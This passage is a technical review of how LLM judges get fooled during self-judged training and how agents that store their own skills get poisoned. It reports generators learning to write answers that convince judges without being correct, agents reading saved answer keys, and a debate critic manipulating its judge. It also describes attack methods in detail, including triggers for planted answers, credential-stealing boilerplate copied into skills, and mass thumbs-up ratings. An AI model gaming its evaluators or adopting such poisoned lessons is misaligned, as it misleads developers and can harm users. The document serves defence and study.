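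Companies that sell access to their models often don't disclose this information. The developer can then measure how close a candidate judge is to the generator by having the candidate and several unrelated judges score the same answers from the generator. If the candidate consistently gives higher scores than the other judges, and people don't agree with those scores, it is probably too close to the generator to be a useful check.

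The developer should test the judge on examples that weren't used to choose or tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt on 15 software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time.

Finally, the training job should be able to send the judge answers and receive scores, but not change the judge's weights, scoring criteria or software. The generator shouldn't be able to read saved evaluation results either. In early runs described in the same paper, agents with file access worked in folders that contained results from previous evaluations, so they could read the answer key. Running the judge on a separate machine, under an account that the generator's tools can't use, prevents both problems.

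Some developers will want to update the judge as the generator improves, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2's critic. They should do this between rounds, using labels from people or a reliable program, and never by copying the generator's latest weights. The new judge should pass the same tests as the old one before replacing it. Both judges should then score a fixed set of answers so a person can review the verdicts that changed.

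## Making the judge solve the problem first and checking it against hidden answers

A judge that reads an answer before solving the problem itself tends to grade how convincing the answer looks. Using a judge from another model family only partly solves this, because models from different families often accept the same wrong answers. A stronger measure is to have the judge solve the problem first and accept only answers that match its own. The developer can also compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers hidden from both the judge and the training process. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests both measures in a self-judged loop.

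### A loop in which only the score improved

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B both generated and judged the answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. Answers passed if they scored 0.5 or more. Each preference pair combined a passing answer with a failing answer to the same question, and DPO trained a small set of added weights on those pairs.

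The generator had to reply in a fixed format, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. This kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason at length.

On 1,319 unseen questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model had become very good at arithmetic.

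When Zhou took the reward from the answer key instead, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points. The judge's verdicts, not DPO, therefore caused the inflation.

The inflation does not happen every time. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy barely moved, and in the other two the pass rate did not rise. One run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe. In the three inflated runs the answers also grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Answer length is very easy to monitor, so an increase is a useful early warning.

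### How far the score can drift from the truth

As before, let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The pass rate is

$$P=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

and the gap between the pass rate and the truth is

$$G=P-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts right answers that fail. Since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and the second term only reduces the gap, $G$ is at most $1-a$.

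At the start of Zhou's main experiment, the generator was right 20.9% of the time. The judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so

$$G=0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036\approx0.507$$

This matches the measured difference, 0.716 − 0.209. By the end, the gap was about 0.74, close to its ceiling of 0.80, so the judge was accepting about 93% of wrong answers.

Larger models did not avoid the problem. Zhou ran the same loop at four sizes and tested each on 128 questions.

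| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% → 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% → 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% → 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% → 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

A training loop is most exposed to inflated scores on hard questions, because the score can overstate the generator's accuracy only by the share of questions the generator gets wrong. If it already answers 95% correctly, the overstatement is at most five percentage points. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that generators exploited their judges only on hard questions.

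A small gap does not prove that the judge is accurate, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. On Simonds and colleagues' simple integrals, for example, both error rates are about 10%, but the gap is only −0.8 points at the model's initial accuracy of 54%. *RLSR* (2025), which describes the same experiment, reports that the false-positive rate slowly rose during training, so developers should track $f$ as well as $G$.

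### Why more judges did not solve it

Zhou gave the wrong answers from the main experiment to judges that had played no part in the training. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate rose from 48% on answers from the start of training to 57% on those from the end, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the generator's family, accepted 77% of the final wrong answers.

A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the best of three runs, and 65% on average. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% in the best run. Shared errors therefore explain only a small part of the failure, which came mostly from each judge accepting too many wrong answers individually.

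When Zhou used the panel's verdicts as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the generator had learned to write answers that convinced judges in general.

Zhou offers a mathematical argument for why this happens. Let $s$ measure how convincing an answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts it, which never falls as $s$ rises. Suppose that the judges decide independently once $s$ is fixed. A panel that requires unanimity then accepts with probability $\prod_i q_i(s)$. Majority voting and other ordinary rules accept at least as often:

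$$h(s)\ \ge\ \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If the generator can push $s$ high enough for every judge to accept almost anything, the panel will too. Three judges that each independently accept a wrong answer 60% of the time will all accept 21.6% of wrong answers. If each accepts a wrong answer 95% of the time, all three will accept 85.7%.

The argument assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal and that the generator can raise it on wrong answers. The first assumption would fail for a judge that ran a calculation, because polishing a wrong answer would not make the calculation agree with it. The assumption is a simplification even for language models, since training changed Llama's acceptance rate much less than Gemma's.

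Panels also carry less information than their size suggests when nobody is training against them. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

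More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

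The effect of a shared developer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models sharing a developer or architecture had more strongly correlated errors. But in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company.

### Solving before judging

Zhou's remedy changes what the judge has to do before it gives a verdict:

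1. The judge writes its own answer to the question in a fixed format.
2. It compares that answer with the generator's.
3. The generator's answer passes only if the two match.

In a test on 128 questions, making the judge write down its own answer and tying its verdict to that answer lowered Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. The baseline prompt also told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure, but left it free to give any verdict. The judge could see the generator's answer under both prompts. Telling it to think independently was therefore not enough to prevent most of the false positives.

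The lower figure amounts to about one accepted error, but a larger test supports it. Zhou hid the generator's answer completely and had the same model solve all 1,319 test questions. The model again accepted about 1% of wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of right ones. Llama-3.1-8B also did much better when it had to answer first, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers.

This way of judging has a much lower ceiling on errors. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has reached the same wrong answer. If the judge correctly solves a share $c$ of the questions that the generator got wrong, then

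$$f\ \le\ 1-c\qquad\text{and so}\qquad G\ \le\ (1-a)(1-c)$$

With $c=0.93$, the false-positive rate cannot exceed 0.07. With $a=0.20$, the gap cannot exceed 0.056. The measured false-positive rate was lower than its limit because two wrong answers usually differ. The judge with a false-positive rate of 0.719 exceeded that limit, so it was not really solving the problems, regardless of its instructions.

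The method also worked as a training reward. Across three runs in which Qwen3-4B was both generator and judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same questions, the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The method kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but the generator's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat. Zhou also tested the method on Gemma's answers, but Qwen3-4B solved the problems in that test, so the generator and judge were separate models.

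The main reservation is that the generator was restricted. In the Qwen loop, only the judge could reason at length, so the same model solved 93% of the problems as judge and about 20% as generator. If both roles could reason equally well, the judge would tend to fail on the same questions as the generator, and $c$ could be far below the judge's average accuracy. Rewarding answers that match the model's own answer would then be close to self-labelling, and would similarly tend to reinforce common mistakes.

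Few developers will get this protection by default. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the judge templates that come with eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant templates made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had it work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

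### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Gozel also tested the method on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in batches, and after each batch, the two highest-scoring programs guided the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. No model's weights changed, and different models wrote and judged the programs.

One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge solved the task first, no program in either run scored highly while failing the hidden tests.

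On a second task, reading durations written as text, making the judge solve the problem first increased the number of overrated programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one of the two runs, the final programs passed exactly the same share of those tests, while the judge's score was 0.99.

A developer can look for this problem in advance by having the judge solve sample tasks and grading its solutions with hidden tests. In Gozel's trial, this cost between 3 and 15 pence per judge. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time and was hardly fooled on it even with the ordinary prompt, so a more capable model is not always the better judge. Given Opus's rate of one in three, its clean results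 on the interval task may owe something to luck, and three attempts are too few to rely on. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the programs and tests needed to check the scores.)

Zhou found the same limit on harder programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between the pass rate it gave and the pass rate on hidden tests grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with 16, so the gap can grow even when the generator's reasoning is unrestricted. Solving the problem first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 when the judge was Qwen3-8B, but raised it to 0.637 when the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, which usually solved the problems wrongly.

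A judge can do worse with a wrong solution than with none. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals graded answers to difficult business questions, and language models then tried to pick the right answer from each pair. Cohen's kappa measured the models' agreement with the experts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it scored 0.30 with no reference answer, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with one written by an expert.

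The method also needs answers that software can match. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is acceptable, but harms it when there are many, because the judge starts marking correct sentences as errors. However, *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained on their own verdicts improved more when the judge could see a good reference answer, even on open-ended tasks. Those references came from stronger models or people, and the study measured overall quality, so a reference may improve an essay judge on average while still misleading it about particular details.

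Debate is an alternative for tasks where answers can't be checked by matching. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a second model criticizes each answer before a separate judge decides. On mathematics problems, this closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and claiming catastrophic errors, and the researchers had to limit the length of its visible arguments to keep accuracy from collapsing.

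### What an attacker can still do

Making the judge solve the problem first blocks attacks that work through persuasion. Self-praise, fake scores and near-empty answers earn no reward if the final answer does not match. For full protection, the developer should hide the generator's answer while the judge is solving, because it could contain instructions on what to write. Software can then compare the two answers. The judge has to solve each question only once, however many answers the generator writes.

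A backdoor shared by the model and its judge could defeat this protection. If a trigger in the question makes the model give a planted answer, the judge may reach the same answer, and training would then reward it and reject the right one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Asking the judge to show its reasoning may not help either, since *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes a backdoor that steers both the written reasoning and the final answer while the model looks normal in ordinary tests.

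The ceiling on $f$ does not reveal the backdoor, because $c$ is an average over many questions. Suppose the judge normally solves 93% of questions, and a trigger in one question out of every 1,000 makes it always give the planted answer. Its measured solving rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but on the triggered questions $c$ is zero and the judge accepts every planted answer. A solver that does not share the backdoor avoids this, which is another reason to separate the judge from the model in training.

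An attacker without a backdoor could fill the training data with questions that the judge confidently gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues' first attack chose questions in a similar way, although their judge did not solve them first. Matching also checks only the final answer, so harmful text beside a correct number would still pass, as it did with Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts.

### Running a hidden-answer check

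The hidden questions should resemble the training questions, and a person or a reliable program should verify every answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for a popular benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned. Errors in the answer key can also cause harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one corrupted label led an automatic optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

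The set of questions with hidden answers must be large enough for the generator to get many of them wrong, because the judge's false-positive rate can only be measured on wrong answers. With 400 wrong answers and a true rate of 10%, the estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points. A generator that is right 60% of the time needs about 1,000 questions to produce that many wrong answers, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 4,000. Sampling several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed, but repeated answers to one question add less information than answers to new ones.

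The questions and answer key should be kept on a machine that the training job cannot read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for training a coding model, whose developers graded each submission in a separate environment and removed project history that might have revealed the solution. The check should also return only overall scores, so that nobody can tune the model to individual questions.

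To help detect a leak, the developer can include a few impossible questions, perhaps 20, whose recorded answers are random numbers. A model that hasn't seen the answer key will almost never match them, so several matches mean it has probably seen the key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends this kind of trap after agents that had read saved answers scored 100%, when their true success rate was 68%. One such trap later caught an agent using saved labels.

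Ordinary questions will rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so the developer should also collect suspicious phrases from backdoor scans and from word counts of the seed data, then add each phrase to about ten of the hidden questions. If a phrase produces a planted answer 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten questions will show it. For comparison, the developer should also make versions of the questions with a random phrase of the same length. The developer should then look for cases where the generator and judge give the same wrong answer, which happened for only about 1% of wrong answers in Zhou's test. A common misconception could also cause these matches, so a person should review them.

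A set written in advance cannot contain prompts that an attacker adds later. So in each round, someone should also answer a small random sample of the prompts used in training and compare those answers with the judge's verdicts.

Before training starts, the developer should measure $a$, $t$, $f$ and $G$ on the starting checkpoint and fix a stopping rule. Lyu and colleagues tested their generators every 10 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that used it and passed despite being wrong had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive tests. The same rule works for the false-positive rate. With a starting rate of 10% and 400 wrong answers per test, chance alone would trigger the rule about 0.1% of the time, while a real rise to 20% would trigger it about 96% of the time. Matches on the impossible questions should stop the run immediately.

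The hidden set becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers choose a checkpoint by its hidden score, they favour models that happen to suit those questions. Replacing about a quarter of the questions every few rounds limits this, and developers can use the remaining questions to tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the new material. They should also remove any question that someone has opened to diagnose a fault. A reserve that nobody uses until the final test before release gives a less biased measurement.

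When the check stops a run, the two parts of the set help locate the fault. If the false-positive rate has risen on ordinary questions, the generator has probably learned to convince the judge, and the developer should change how the judge reaches its verdicts before returning to an earlier checkpoint. If the judge has failed only on questions containing one particular phrase, a backdoor is more likely, and the developer has to restart from a checkpoint that predates the suspect data.

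## Protecting agents that learn from their own experience after release

A hidden-answer check can stop a training run, but a released system may keep learning after training ends. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, can save lessons from its work and use them on later tasks, even though its weights never change. An attacker who influences those lessons can change what the agent does on those tasks.

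### How an agent writes its own lessons

Designs differ, but most agents of this kind repeat a similar cycle:

1. The agent receives a task, and software searches a library for stored skills that match it. A skill is a short program or a set of written instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task with those skills in its prompt.
3. The agent, or another model working with it, reviews the attempt and decides what worked. Some systems also compare the result with a reference answer.
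4. The reviewing model writes the lesson as a new skill, or edits an old one, and stores it for later tasks.

Learning from experience after release resembles self-judged training because the model learns from material it produced itself, so an error in one round can affect the next. The main difference is that a stored skill is text, whereas training spreads what the model learns across billions of weights that nobody can read. A developer can therefore read a stored skill, test the agent without it and delete it.

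The drawback is that a single stored skill can affect the very next task that retrieves it, whereas GRPO has to sample a behaviour many times before it becomes common. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes the company Zep's own skill library, warns that a poisoned skill is more dangerous than a poisoned memory because agents treat skills as instructions.

### Copying a malicious skill

Many coding agents use shared libraries that accept contributions from outsiders. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can write its own malicious skill after reading someone else's, without running the original.

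Researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 ordinary ones. Each appeared to be a useful programming tool but contained code for stealing passwords and keys, hidden in what looked like standard boilerplate. For each task, the agent saw the five most closely matching skills as reference text and wrote a new tool. It often copied the boilerplate along with the harmful code, ran the result and saved it for retrieval in later tasks.

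Wu and colleagues measured this with the agent self-poisoning rate, the share of tasks in which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces the planted pattern. It is the product of two other rates:

$$\text{self-poisoning rate}=\Pr(\text{planted skill in prompt})\times\Pr(\text{copied}\mid\text{in prompt})$$

The first was 78.4% for every model because all of them used the same search software. The second ranged from 25.9% to 53.3%. Multiplying the two gives self-poisoning rates of 20.3% to 41.8% across six models. In the control condition, the library held the same eight skills without the boilerplate or the harmful code. Agents copied from these harmless versions in 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks, 18 to 32 percentage points below the attack rate for the same model.

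The 153 tasks were those likely to require programming tools. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 41.8% on these tasks and 25.8% on the full benchmark of 500. All runs used a sandbox with fake credentials. The agent stored its new skills without judging whether they were worth keeping, so the experiment shows a model learning from its own bad output, but doesn't show a corrupted judge approving that output.

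### After the planted skills were gone

Deleting the eight planted skills did not always end the attack. Wu and colleagues removed them after the first round, then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the remaining library with skills the agent had just written. By the last round, the self-poisoning rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next had roughly doubled to 68%, the worst result. Gemma 4's rate rose slightly to 29.4%, Devstral's stayed about level, GPT-OSS's halved, and those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax fell almost to zero.

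DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the planted skills most often, so a tendency to copy does not by itself explain which infections last. Wu and colleagues compare the process to an epidemic, in which each malicious skill produces on average

$$\rho=c\,q\,\phi$$

new ones per round. Here $c$ is the chance that the agent copies the skill after retrieving it, $q$ is how often the search retrieves it in a round, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that enter the next library. The infection tends to spread if $\rho$ is above 1 and die out if it is below. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general-purpose tools that kept matching new tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote narrow ones, and the search never retrieved its malicious copies again.

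The formula is better at explaining the pattern than at predicting it. Estimates from the first round put $\rho$ at 5.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose infection then collapsed. These estimates were based on how often the search would retrieve each skill without competition from the agent's other new skills.

Ordinary scanners were unreliable. One code scanner caught 85% of the malicious skills that agents wrote, but only 7% after a one-line change to how their code sent data. A list of forbidden names caught none, because the agents chose new names.

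A short addition to the system prompt worked much better. It told the agent to distrust boilerplate presented as mandatory and not to copy it unless the task needed it. This cut the self-poisoning rate to 1.8% or less in the main tests and to 6.7% or less (one task out of 15) in every test, with no significant loss in completed tasks. General warnings to be careful worked less well, leaving the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30% to 31%. Reworded attacks also failed against the specific instruction, but Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew its exact wording and tuned the boilerplate to get around it.

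### Poisoning the tasks an agent learns from

An attacker may not need to supply a skill. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from practice tasks. A solver model attempts the tasks, and an evolver model turns the results into skills. In the main tests, the same underlying model played both roles, but reference answers determined which attempts counted as correct.

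The attacker could add 20 tasks, with their reference answers, to a set of 40 or 50 clean ones, and could later put a trigger into a task given to the agent. The attacker could not directly change the agent's skills, its weights or the records of its work, but knew how the learning system worked, had the clean practice tasks, and could refine the poisoned tasks on a private copy of the system.

Each poisoned task contained the trigger and an instruction to do something extra when the trigger appears. The solver followed the instruction, and its attempt counted as correct because it matched the reference answer. After the same pattern appeared in many successful attempts, the evolver recorded it as a general rule. From then on, the trigger could set off the behaviour even in tasks without the instruction.

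The first version of the attack succeeded if the agent added an attacker-chosen output, such as an extra line, to an otherwise normal answer. Across four learning systems and three sets of tasks, the agent did this on an average of 79.6% of triggered tasks, ranging from 59.3% to 100%. Its accuracy on clean tasks was only 1.1 points lower than after learning from clean data.

In the second version, the reference answers were wrong in a consistent way, and the instruction presented the error as the last step of the solution. One agent learned to add 1 to numerical answers when the trigger appeared, so it calculated 24 correctly and then answered 25. On questions about tables, the trigger caused wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions that Kimi K2.5 otherwise got right and 54.1% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 otherwise got right. With a different learning system, the figure for Kimi K2.5 was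 34.0%.

One of the four systems, SkillOpt, rejected any edit that lowered the score on held-out tasks. The first version of the attack still succeeded against SkillOpt 66.7% to 100% of the time, because an extra line does not make the answer wrong. Lin and colleagues leave defences to future work.

In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked SkillOpt with a simpler method. They put a trigger into 30% of 400 practice questions and replaced the reference answers to those questions with a fixed phrase. In all three runs, the agent wrote itself a rule linking the trigger to the phrase. It gave the phrase on all 200 triggered test questions and on none of the 200 clean ones. Deleting the rule, which is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights, stopped the behaviour in the run where they tried it.

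The same method failed on spreadsheet tasks, where no run kept an exact rule. The model that wrote the lessons tended to generalise, which removed the precise wording the attack needed.

### User ratings as a third route

Some developers train released models further on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This training changes the weights, so the developer can't undo it by deleting a stored skill and has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

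In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an attack of this kind on models with 7 billion parameters. The simulated attacker was an ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate answers. The prompts made the model choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and the attacker gave the false one a thumbs-up. These ratings made up 10% of 2,000 training examples.

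After the attack, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. It also wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Answers to open-ended factual questions were harder to corrupt. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The effect was also much weaker with DPO than with the main training method, which learns from single ratings instead of pairs.

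Adding honest ratings gave little protection against malicious ones. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. A small group of users could plausibly supply 100 ratings.

A coordinated campaign against a commercial system is still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers might draw out biased answers and reward them until the model's behaviour shifts, but they do not report a case. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that companies use. If user ratings decide which skills an agent keeps, users might also vote a harmful skill into its library, though none of these experiments tested that.

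The rule against majority-vote training on live prompts makes sense for ratings too. A developer who still wants to train on ratings should limit how many count from one account or on one narrow subject, because the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share. Software can also discard ratings when the prompt already contains the answer. This filter would have caught the prompts in the laboratory attack, but an attacker could look for prompts that produce the same answer without quoting it.

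### Quarantine, approval and deletion

New skills should first go into a quarantine area that the agent's search cannot reach. In a design by Wu and colleagues, a curator signs each approved skill with a private key and enters it in a log that the agent cannot change. The search returns only skills with both a valid signature and a log entry. Wu and colleagues prove that unapproved skills saved by the agent then have almost no chance of returning to its prompt through the search. The developer also has to close other routes, such as error messages and memory summaries that quote quarantined skills. The proof does not cover a malicious skill that the curator approves by mistake.

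Quarantine also doesn't protect the task in which the agent writes the skill, because the agent can run the code before storing it. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that rejected malicious skills when the agent tried to store them. It kept all of them out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the agent had already run the harmful code. Agents should therefore run new code without real credentials and with outgoing connections blocked.

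Something other than the agent has to approve each skill. An agent that followed a poisoned instruction while solving a task may see nothing wrong with the rule it learned. A good validation score doesn't show that a skill is safe either. In results on SkillOpt, Koh and colleagues found that a harmful edit can get through alongside a useful one that raises the score, so the approver should test edits one at a time.

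The validation answers should come from a different source than the practice tasks. In a smaller experiment, Koh and colleagues poisoned the answers to 10 of 100 practice questions, and clean validation data kept the harmful rule out. The rule got in when at least 5 of the 100 validation answers were poisoned in the same way, though the researchers ran each case only once.

A person should review any rule that applies only when a particular word, label or reference appears. The trigger is usually visible in a written instruction, so the reviewer can compare results on ordinary tasks with and without it, instead of searching thousands of candidate words. Triggers are easier to hide in skills made of code, so those skills need closer inspection.

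The developer should also record what each skill came from: the task, the reference answer, the agent's work and every stored skill in the prompt at the time. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a similar system for agent memory, which signs each entry, lists the entries it was derived from, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted ancestor. The agent's software has to create these records as it writes each entry, because the source cannot be recovered later from the wording. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that summarising can remove a claim's source, and an ordinary remark may then look like an established fact.

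When a source proves malicious, the developer should also withdraw everything derived from it. Koh and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack whose skills kept working after the records behind them were removed. According to *Learning by Doing*, deleting a record in Zep's library immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable. This depends on complete records of each skill's sources, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes losing track of where memories came from when systems merge them as an especially neglected problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found leftover content after incomplete deletion and called verified forgetting an open problem.

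Withdrawing all descendants will also remove many harmless skills. In the first round of the *EVOMAL* experiment, a planted skill was in the prompt for about 120 of the 153 tasks, but agents copied it in only 31 to 64 of them. If the agent saved one skill per task, the developer would withdraw about 120 skills, including 56 to 89 without the planted code. Scanners cannot reliably tell which skills contain the code, so it is safer to withdraw them all and have the agent repeat those tasks with a clean library. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists replaying work from a safe checkpoint among its recovery steps.
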